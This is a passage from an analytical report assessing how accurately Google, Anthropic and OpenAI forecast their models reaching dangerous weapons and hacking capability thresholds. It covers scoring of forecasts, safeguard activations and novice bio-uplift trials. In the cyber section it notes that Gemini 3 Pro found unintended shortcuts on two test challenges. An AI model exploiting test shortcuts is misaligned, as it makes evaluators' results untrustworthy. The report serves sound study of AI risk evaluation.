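Google relied more heavily on its negative forecasts. After testing Gemini 2.0, it was confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none in testing. For the May version of 2.5 Pro, Google reran only some of the cyber tests. It skipped the weapons and AI research tests because the March version had been below the alert thresholds in those areas. This saves a lot of work on minor updates, but it means Google sometimes skips a test because of the forecast that the test would check.

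### Deep Think and the weapons alert

On 1 August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google considered the model an exceptional improvement and ran the full set of tests. It reported in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

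Google based this mainly on expert judgment. Eight specialists from inside the company and seven from outside worked through specific attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought the model would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

The other evidence was less alarming. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, but on open-ended questions it still could not consistently help with all the difficult steps. Google had found the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May.

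Deep Think had passed the alert threshold, and Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. The company released it with additional safeguards, including blocks on dangerous answers, usage monitoring, and account bans. Under the scoring rules, this counts as precautionary activation. Google took this step ten weeks after Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 and two weeks after OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent.

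Google had not forecast this. In May it wrote that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the weapons level, but twelve weeks later it could not tell whether one had. The gap between the two thresholds is supposed to prevent this by ensuring that a model sets off the alert well before it might reach the critical level.

Part of the jump probably came from better testing. Google added the expert exercise to its usual weapons tests, and wrote that it had become better at identifying where its models gave significant uplift. If the same experts had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring, they might have found that it reached the alert threshold too, and Deep Think's result would have been less surprising.

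By November, further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL [critical capability level] was not met", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). So the May prediction had been right, although Google could not say so in August.

This is also the only one of the three companies' first precautionary activations for weapons that ended in a clear finding, which was that the model had not crossed the threshold. It is a single case, and the company was judging its own model, but it is a reason not to treat a precautionary activation as a probable crossing.

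### Gemini 3 Pro under the new definitions

On 22 September 2025, between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a new version of its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) described a new critical level for harmful manipulation as one of the main changes. Google also reworded the two levels that had set off alerts.

| Critical level | Before September 2025 | From September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
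| CBRN uplift 1 | Significantly helps an attacker with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

In both cases, Google switched from assessing what a model enables people to do to assessing how much harm would probably result. It said the new framework was better calibrated to the real world. Expected harm is arguably the right thing to measure, but it is harder to estimate than a tenfold fall in cost. Google calls its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios "highly uncertain".

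Under the new wording, Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below the weapons alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed. The placement changed because Google had revised the definition and how it judged the evidence, not because the model was weaker in biology. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions and about as well on virology troubleshooting.

The evidence was reasonably reassuring, though. Experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved attackers time by summarising public information, but not in enough detail to act on. Outside testers thought it might save time for people with technical training, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted real laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. Google kept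 the weapons safeguards in place as a precaution.

The hacking alert stayed on for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. It found unintended shortcuts on two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both without them.

For comparison, Google reported that the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of 12 challenges, although it had reported 4 in earlier model cards. A model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needs to succeed only once, so extra attempts alone could raise a score. The improvement over Gemini 2.5 was large whether its score is taken as 4 or 6.

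With 11 of its 12 challenges solved, the old test could hardly show that a model was safely below the critical level. Google had prepared a harder set of 13 challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Google treated this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

The model completed none of the 13 challenges, which is decent but not conclusive evidence that it was below the critical level. If the challenges are a fair sample of such attacks, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that can complete up to about a fifth of them (1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.21). The model scored near the maximum on the old test and zero on the new one, so neither test shows how far it was from the critical level.

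Outside testers also examined Gemini 3 Pro, and Google found their results consistent with its own. But Google did not name the testers, which makes their findings harder to check.

### The models of 2026

Google published less about the cyber alert in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and had passed the alert threshold, but was still below the critical level. The card does not give the number of challenges solved. Deep Think mode, which lets the model reason for longer, did not help, and it did considerably worse once Google accounted for the cost of running it.

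Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds for weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, but scores in AI research had risen steadily from model to model. Google tests this ability with five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, scored so that a good human-written solution gets 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73, Deep Think 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

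Google described Gemini 3 Pro's score as "substantially below" the alert threshold for AI research, and said only that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was below it. The gap may therefore be closing, but nobody outside Google can tell how quickly without knowing where the threshold is.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company ran additional cyber tests on that smaller model and placed it below the critical level. For the other areas, the company relied on its Gemini 3.1 Pro results because it had found no meaningful new capabilities in those areas.

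On 16 July, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) quoted Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, as saying "we would not be launching" if a model reached a critical level before the right safeguards were ready. She said Google's models had not yet reached that threshold. The company was strengthening its safeguards anyway. The Decoder reported that Google had added stronger protections against weapons misuse and cyber attacks with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

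| Model | Hard cyber challenges solved | Cyber alert | Weapons alert | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to May 2025 | 4 of 12 | Passed | Not passed | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 4 of 12 | Passed | Passed | Cyber not reached; weapons not ruled out until later |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12; none of 13 harder ones | Passed | Not passed (new definition) | Not reached |
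| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Not given | Passed | Not passed | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Not given | Already passed by earlier models | Relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reached, or judged unlikely |

The table does not include the later Gemini 4 Argon, whose card Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October 2026. That card could change the overall pattern, so the findings here apply only to the five models listed.

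### An alert that stays on

By the time of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the cyber alert had been on for about a year and had stayed on through four more models. The alert is hard to call a false alarm, because Google had said only that a crossing was possible, and the models did improve quickly, from solving a third of the hard challenges to solving nearly all of them in about eight months. The alert also led to more testing and earlier safeguards, as Google intended.

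A model may have crossed the critical level for hacking without Google declaring it, since Google both sets the level and judges the results. The best evidence against this is that Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 harder challenges. Google's own rules are weaker evidence against it. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it is supposed to say so and add safeguards. It did this for Deep Think on weapons, which shows that it is willing to, but it has not done so for any of the five models on hacking.

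That evidence is weaker for 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor, but Google did not publish the model's results on the harder challenges in the model card. The same month, OpenAI applied its High level in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. The two companies define their levels differently, so both could have been right, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

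The cyber alert is therefore best described as a deliberately early warning. If four more models reach the alert threshold without reaching the critical level, the gap between the two was wider than those models' combined progress. A wide gap is safer than one that is too narrow, but nearly every new flagship model now reaches the alert threshold, so it no longer distinguishes between models. The useful information now comes from direct tests of the critical level.

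Google could make the alert useful again by raising its threshold. Its framework allows this if a model has passed an alert but remains far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. The wording of the Gemini 3 Pro report suggests that Google may already have done so in 2025. Google credits the jump to 11 of 12 with "bringing Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold", but Gemini 2.5 Pro had supposedly already passed that threshold with 4. Because Google hasn't published its thresholds, readers can't tell whether a model has improved or the threshold has changed.

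The weapons alert is closer to a false alarm. It was on for one model, which Google later found had not reached the critical level, and the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not set it off. Even this is uncertain, because the alert's definition had changed and Google might have kept it on for Gemini 3 Pro under the old wording.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers

Other large developers have thresholds too. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Elon Musk's company xAI also has a framework, which it used in its April *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) to assess the model's abilities in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful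 manipulation.

A developer can set a threshold but publish so little about its tests that outsiders might not notice a model coming close to it. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what developers had disclosed about their tests. Meta had reported testing for weapons risks but gave no numerical results and almost no detail. Fortune noted that safety experts had also criticised the model card for Meta's Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

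The count of self-forecasts includes no forecasts from Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer, and no crossings that one of them declared without advance notice. But the count is based on publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the other developers may have published forecasts, and their models may have crossed their thresholds. This report also does not establish whether Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have comparable thresholds.

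The number of crossings across the industry without a prior forecast is therefore unknown. Google has declared no crossings and made one precautionary activation, for Deep Think, after a prediction that anything of the kind was unlikely.

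## How often the forecasts came true, and how long they took

Four statements count as self-forecasts, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Three ended in precautionary activation and one is still open. Four weaker statements, which said only that a crossing was possible or hard to rule out, don't count, but the table includes them to show how the record would look under looser rules.

| Developer and date | Threshold | Wording | What settled it | Days from first / last statement | Outcome |
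|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | CBRN-3 | "Substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards" | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 / 87 | (b) |
| OpenAI, 25 February 2025 | High, biology | Models will cross "in the near future" | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 142 / 29 | (b) |
| OpenAI, 18 November 2025 | High, cybersecurity | Models will cross "in the near future" | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 79 / 13 | (b) |
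| Anthropic, 10 November 2026 | AI research | Threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" | Nothing yet | – | (d) |
| *Not counted:* Anthropic, September 2023 | ASL-3 | "Real risk" that the next generation "could qualify" | Claude 3 family, March 2024 | About 6 months | Would be (c) |
| *Not counted:* Google, May 2025 | Cyber uplift 1 | "Possible" in the next few months | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | About 6 months | Would be (c) |
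| *Not counted:* Anthropic, 24 November 2025 | CBRN-4 | Ruling it out "may soon be difficult or impossible" | New policy, 24 February 2026 | 92 / 92 | Would be (e) |
| *Not counted:* OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | 25 / 25 | Would be (a) |

### Three ways to count the hits

The share of forecasts that came true ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on what counts as coming true. The last column of the next table adds the three weaker statements that could be checked against a later model. It leaves out the CBRN-4 warning because Anthropic replaced that threshold before any model could show whether the warning was right.

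| What counts as a hit | Three settled self-forecasts | With the weaker statements |
|---|---|---|
| A determined crossing or a precautionary activation | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| Only a determined crossing | 0 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| The very next release reaches the threshold, by finding or as a precaution | 0 or 1 of 3 | 1 or 2 of 6 |

The middle row makes the developers' record look worse than it is. If precautionary activation doesn't count as a hit, it doesn't count as a miss either, so OpenAI's two forecasts stay open. The hacking forecast would then have come true with the Critical finding for Astra, after 287 days instead of 79, bringing the count to 1 of 3 forecasts.

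In the bottom row, both OpenAI forecasts fail because the next models released, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, were below High. This is a harsh reading, since OpenAI never wrote "next model". Anthropic did, and its forecast came true if Opus 4 counts as that model, but not if Sonnet 4, which was released the same day and was below the threshold, also had to cross it.

If the Astra statement's "cannot rule out" counts as a forecast, Google's "possible" and Anthropic's "real risk" should count too. Models fell short after both of those, so the record would be 4 of 4 only if the Astra statement were added alone.

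Even the best of these scores is weak evidence, because it covers only three forecasts. If each of a developer's forecasts has the same probability p of coming true, independently of the others, then three in a row come true with probability p³. For p = 0.29 that is about 2.5%, the usual cutoff for the lower end of a 95% interval. A perfect record of three is therefore compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. Four out of four would raise the lower end only to 40%. The interval for 0 of 3 runs from 0% to 71%, so it overlaps with the interval for 3 of 3.

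A forecaster who was right half the time would get three out of three one time in eight. Showing with the same confidence that a developer's forecasts come true at least 80% of the time would take 17 correct forecasts in a row, or about ten years at the pace since February 2025.

The three forecasts are not really independent either. Anthropic and OpenAI published their biology forecasts one day apart, and both were reacting to the same jump in what reasoning models could do. OpenAI then reused the sentence from its biology forecast to make its forecast about hacking. If the three count as two independent forecasts, the lower end of the interval falls to 16%.

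#### Forecasts without a number

A hit rate also doesn't measure how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score does, with lower scores being better, but it can't be calculated without a numerical probability, and none of the four self-forecasts included one. The table shows what Anthropic's "substantial probability" would have scored under three numerical interpretations.

| "Substantial" read as | Score if it came true | Score if it had not |
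|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The same sentence can score much better or much worse than a coin flip, depending on the probability assigned to the word. After a hit, the company's supporters can read the word as 70%, for a score of 0.09. If Opus 4 had clearly fallen short, they could have read it as 30% and got the same score.

Anthropic has also been unclear about how likely it considers a more ambitious forecast, that very powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* notes that some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50%, while others do not. The forecast does have a date, and the post predicts that it will be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027.

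### Lead times

The three lead times are 79, 87 and 142 days when counted from the first statement, with a median of 87 days (about three months). They are 13, 29 and 87 days when counted from the last statement, with a median of 29 days (about one month).

These figures leave out forecasts that have not come true. A forecast without a deadline stays open until it comes true, and only then counts toward the median. The longer the open forecast about AI research takes to come true, the more the current median will prove too short.

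The lead times got shorter, but this could be chance. Measured from the first statement, the two forecasts settled in 2025 took 87 and 142 days, and the one settled in 2026 took 79. Measured from the last statement, they took 87, 29 and 13 days. If three numbers come in random order, the last is the smallest a third of the time. Adding Astra's 25 days makes the pattern slightly more convincing, because both lead times from 2026 are then shorter than both from 2025 on either measure, but that would still happen by chance one time in six.

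Part of the fall in the second measure comes from OpenAI repeating its warnings more often, not from better foresight. It made three statements about biology over 142 days, or roughly one every seven weeks, and four about hacking over 79 days, or roughly one every three weeks. When a company repeats a warning more often, its latest one will usually be more recent when the model comes out.

### Crossings without a forecast

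A hit rate shows how often warnings came true, but not how often a company crossed a threshold without warning. Across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, there were five occasions when a developer first found that a model had reached one of the main levels, or first acted as if it had.

| Event | Self-forecast beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3, May 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | Yes |
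| Google, CBRN uplift 1, August 2025 | No, Google had called it unlikely |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, September 2026 | No, only "cannot rule out", 25 days earlier |

The developers forecast three of the five cases. Google's failure to forecast is more forgivable than OpenAI's, because Google later concluded that the model had not reached the level. OpenAI had not said beforehand that Astra was likely to cross a threshold, and Astra is the only model in the table that a developer definitely found to have crossed one when it announced the result.

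Anthropic's announcement of 10 November 2026 could count as a sixth crossing, since Anthropic itself declared the threshold met. It had given little warning. SiliconANGLE reported that in August Anthropic wrote that the threshold was not met but that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Its "may imminently meet" warning came only eight days before the announcement. If the announcement counts, the developers forecast three of six crossings.

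### A simple rule for comparison

Someone with no inside knowledge could have predicted that every new flagship model would reach the next threshold. Those predictions would have included all five events in the table, even the two the developers did not forecast, but a great many of them would have been wrong.

| Threshold being watched | Releases | Times the rule was right |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons: Opus and Mythos models from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2 | 12 | 1 |
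| OpenAI, High in biology: GPT-4.5 to ChatGPT agent | 5 | 1 |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity: GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity: GPT-5.4 to Astra | 4 | 1 |
| Google, cyber: Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 | 0 |
| Google, weapons: the same models | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 34 | 5 |

The rule is right about one time in seven. Because it gives a probability of 100% each time, its average Brier score is 0.85, close to the worst possible score of 1. Giving each release a 15% chance would have scored about 0.13, although nobody could have known in advance to use 15%. The totals depend on which releases count as flagships. They also overstate the rule's accuracy, because the OpenAI rows for High start only when OpenAI made its forecasts, and there is no row for Critical in biology.

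The developers raised no false alarms, but the comparison with the rule unfairly favors them. Every forecast under the rule is about a specific model, so each release can produce a false alarm. The four releases below High did not count as false alarms for OpenAI's biology forecast.

A fairer opponent would be as vague as OpenAI. Suppose it predicts, whenever a developer first treats a model as having reached one level, that some model will reach the next level within six months. There are three such occasions:

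- After High in cybersecurity, OpenAI took 208 days to reach Critical, which is just too long.
- After High in biology, OpenAI was still below Critical 321 days later, when it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5.
- After CBRN-3, Anthropic had still not reached CBRN-4 or its successor, CB-2, almost 18 months later. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* attributes the latest result, for Mythos 5.2, to persistent errors of scientific judgment.

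The vague rule was therefore wrong all three times, while the developers' forecasts all came true, as precautionary activations, in under five months. This is the best sign in the record that the developers based their forecasts on real information. They warned when an activation was close, and in May 2025 Anthropic correctly said its models were far from CBRN-4. However, the higher levels may be further apart than the lower ones, which would make the rule less likely to be right.

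### What outsiders forecast

No outside organisation appears to have kept a tally of developers' forecasts about their own models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risk from automated research, and later the August report, but both reviews assessed Anthropic's judgment of models it already had. Several groups forecast the same events themselves and, unlike the developers, gave probabilities and deadlines.

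The largest such effort was a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) published the first results in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Four of the survey's eleven questions were about OpenAI's risk ratings. One asked whether OpenAI would report a High rating for CBRN weapons, before safeguards, by the end of 2025, and the median answer was a 30% chance.

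Respondents had not seen OpenAI's forecast, which came out five weeks after the survey closed. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Even so, many doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with a weapon. Some also expected OpenAI to have a motive to under-report the risk.

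Epoch AI scored the question as Yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the threshold, which gives the median forecast a Brier score of 0.49. This counts OpenAI's precautionary label as a crossing. In their May 2025 LessWrong update, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the survey's organisers had planned to resolve the question as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced the framework in April and no longer tracked CBRN as one category. This independent forecast had the same two problems as the developers' own: the threshold changed, and the company took precautions without deciding whether its model had crossed it.

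The same respondents predicted test scores well. Their median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the best score was 1.13. They were less accurate on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where they predicted 62% and the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI thinks some of them expected developers to avoid reporting scores that would attract scrutiny.

The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users the High question. On 8 July 2025, nine forecasters gave it 40%, according to Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). OpenAI had said 20 days earlier that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and it released ChatGPT agent nine days after the forecast. There was also public evidence that OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% on a virology test where experts averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, according to *AI and Biological Risk*. At some later point, the Metaculus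 figure was only 10%. Forecasters may have decided that the old rating could no longer be issued, in which case their low numbers are weak evidence of what they expected of the models.

For Anthropic, the best outside forecast comes from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Its market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* stood at 72% on 12 April 2025, 40 days before the launch of Opus 4. It is hard to say how good this forecast was, because a Yes required Anthropic to say "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that a system was ASL-3. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, participants in the market's discussion disagreed about whether this was enough. One wanted to resolve the market as Yes, and another objected that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that Opus 4 was ASL-3. Seven weeks after the launch, the price was 89%, so traders still saw some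 chance of a No.

On the market's own wording, the objector had the better argument. Anthropic had hedged explicitly.

Earlier traders expected ASL-3 too soon. In Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system*, they at one point gave a 79% chance that Anthropic would finish a model it would call ASL-3 by March 2025. A related market about any developer, Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3*, resolved to none of the listed quarters, the last of which was the first quarter of 2025. If the Anthropic forecast is also scored as wrong, the 79% gets a Brier score of 0.62.

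| Outside forecast | Date | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports High for CBRN by end of 2025 (survey) | Winter 2024–25 | 30% | Yes, according to Epoch AI | 0.49 |
| Same question (Metaculus) | 8 July 2025 | 40% | Yes, if scored the same way | 0.36 |
| OpenAI reports Medium for cybersecurity by end of 2025 (survey) | Winter 2024–25 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| OpenAI reports Medium for model autonomy by end of 2025 (survey) | Winter 2024–25 | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
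| Anthropic announces an ASL-3 system by end of 2025 (Manifold) | 12 April 2025 | 72% | Disputed | 0.08 if Yes, 0.52 if No |
| Anthropic makes an ASL-4-equivalent determination by 21 May 2027 (FutureSearch) | After 10 November 2026 | 78% | Open | 0.05 if Yes, 0.61 if No |

Outsiders did not predict these events better than the developers did. The two can be compared reasonably well only on OpenAI's High level in biology. Outsiders thought a model was less likely than not to reach that level, while OpenAI said one would. Outsiders had less information, since OpenAI may already have had test results for ChatGPT agent. But they were better at making forecasts that could be scored, at least until the thresholds changed.

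The last row of the table is a forecasting question, still unresolved, that accompanies Anthropic's forecast about AI research. In FutureSearch's estimate, which appears to be machine-generated, the announcement of 10 November doesn't count as a determination because it named no model. Most of the estimated 78% probability comes from the chance that Anthropic will formally activate stronger safeguards. The company's target for comprehensive monitoring under those safeguards is 1 January 2027. The Straits Times reported on 30 November that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, so a finding about a specific model may have to wait. The question could therefore resolve as Yes without anyone learning whether the doubling that Anthropic expects has taken place.

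## How much a correct forecast shows when the developer decides the outcome

All three forecasts that came true did so when the company that had made the forecast chose to apply its own safeguards. A sceptic could argue from this that the hits are nearly worthless as evidence about the models:

1. The developer makes the forecast.
2. It chooses the tests and the scores that count.
3. It decides how much proof it needs.
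4. It decides which model to release, and when.
5. It announces the result.
6. It can therefore bring about the outcome it predicted.
7. So a hit is weak evidence of what the model can do.

### Which steps hold

Developers make the forecasts, announce the results and largely control the tests. Deloitte, SecureBio and Irregular ran some of the tests, but the developers decided how much weight to give each result. A developer has even more discretion once its tests become too easy for its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff for its finding on automated research.

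When a developer decides whether its own forecast came true, the standard of proof it uses matters most. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High but not o3, although it had not shown that either was dangerous. Release timing matters less because OpenAI's forecasts had no deadline.

The sixth step is the weak one, because a company that can make its own forecast come true does not necessarily do so. OpenAI could have quickly fulfilled its biology forecast by labelling o3 High in April 2025, but it did not. In cybersecurity, it decided against the High label for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex before applying it to a later model. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 but decided the same day that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need it.

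A forecast can help bring about the predicted outcome even when the developer acts in good faith. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold builds the safeguards in advance. Once they exist, they are fairly easy to switch on, and the company does so if the tests are inconclusive. Anthropic went further and decided, before it tested Opus 4, to apply the safeguards to its next top model.

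### How much an activation should change an outsider's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event supports a claim. It is the chance of the event if the claim is true, divided by its chance if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's earlier odds by this ratio gives its new odds.

Suppose a company would activate its safeguards 95% of the time after a real crossing, and 70% of the time without one. Activation is then about 1.4 times as likely after a crossing as without one (0.95 ÷ 0.70). Someone who had put the chance of a crossing at 30% should raise it only to 37% after learning that the company activated its safeguards. The next table varies the 70% figure. All these numbers are illustrative.

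| Chance of activation without a crossing | Likelihood ratio | A 30% chance of a crossing becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 37% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 50% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 67% |

If a company builds the safeguards early because of its forecast, and this moves it from the 40% row to the 70% row, then confirmation of the forecast is less informative.

Nobody has measured how often developers activate safeguards for a model and later find that it had not reached the threshold. It has happened at least once, when Google activated safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and later found that the model had not reached the critical level.

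Under the same assumptions, a decision not to activate is much stronger evidence than a decision to activate. It would happen 5% of the time when the model had crossed the threshold and 30% of the time when it had not, so it divides the odds of a crossing by six. A 30% chance would fall to about 7%. Anthropic's clearance of Sonnet 4 may therefore be more informative than its activation for Opus 4. A declaration that a model has crossed the threshold is also stronger evidence than an activation. If a company would declare a crossing in 60% of cases where one had occurred and 5% of cases where it had not, a declaration like OpenAI's about Astra multiplies the odds by 12.

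### The reply: forecasts are for getting ready

A developer could accept all this and answer that it made the forecasts to get safeguards ready. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped run a large laboratory trial of AI models in 2025, separates the question of when a company should start building safeguards from when they have to work reliably. Like the developers, he argues that a company shouldn't wait until a trial shows danger, because safeguards take too long to build. Using them early also gives a company time to make them block fewer harmless requests.

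On this view, a forecast succeeds if the safeguards are in place by the time the model needs them. Having safeguards ready is a good reason to make forecasts, but under this definition a correct forecast shows little about the model. The definition must also specify what counts as failure, because otherwise a company that applied every safeguard to every model would always succeed.

Safeguards can also be ready but inadequate. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although safeguards were improving. For some kinds of request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier.

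| Failure | Closest case |
|---|---|
| A model that has crossed reaches users without the safeguards | o3, if it had already reached High in biology |
| The safeguards come too late for work inside the company | Astra, since OpenAI had to pause internal work that lacked the new protections |
| The safeguards are in place but attackers can defeat them | Every system that UK AISI tested, to very different degrees |
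| The safeguards restrict legitimate users although the model is not dangerous | Possibly Deep Think, which Google later placed below the critical level |

By this measure, the three forecasts did well, because the safeguards were in place when Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were released. The main doubt is about o3, and whether it is justified depends on what the models of 2025 could actually do.

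### Had the models of 2025 crossed?

The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The rest could use the internet but not AI. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

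Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, but chance could explain even that gap. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

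The whole interval lies below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable in a real-world trial. Participants could use Opus 4, so the trial is some evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed CBRN-3. The trial is harder to apply to OpenAI's High level, because OpenAI has not given a number for "meaningful" help.

However, so few people in the trial finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would therefore have missed a doubling 64% of the time, whereas it would have found no effect about 95% of the time if there were none. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5 against a doubling (0.95 ÷ 0.64) and 3.5 against a tripling. Against a doubling, then, the headline result is almost as weak as an activation in the first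 row of the table.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Modest help can compound over a whole project, since a 1.42-fold gain at each of three independent stages would make a combined gain of about 2.9-fold. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have gained more.

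The study provides little evidence about the model that settled OpenAI's forecast, ChatGPT agent, which is not on the list of models that participants could use. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks.

Like the developers, experts and experienced forecasters had expected more from these models. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. According to METR, some of them lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

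#### Evidence that points the other way

AI helped novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who had models from the same period were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus.

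The two kinds of result are compatible if novices cannot turn a good written answer into good laboratory work. They may lack hands-on skill, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, also found mistakes in the choice of materials when they reread the conversations and notebooks from Hong's trial. In one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Many of the others had failed before their practical skill mattered, and the models had often given wrong advice.

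This supports the view that the models of 2025 were below the threshold, but it raises concern about later ones, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on people's inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills.

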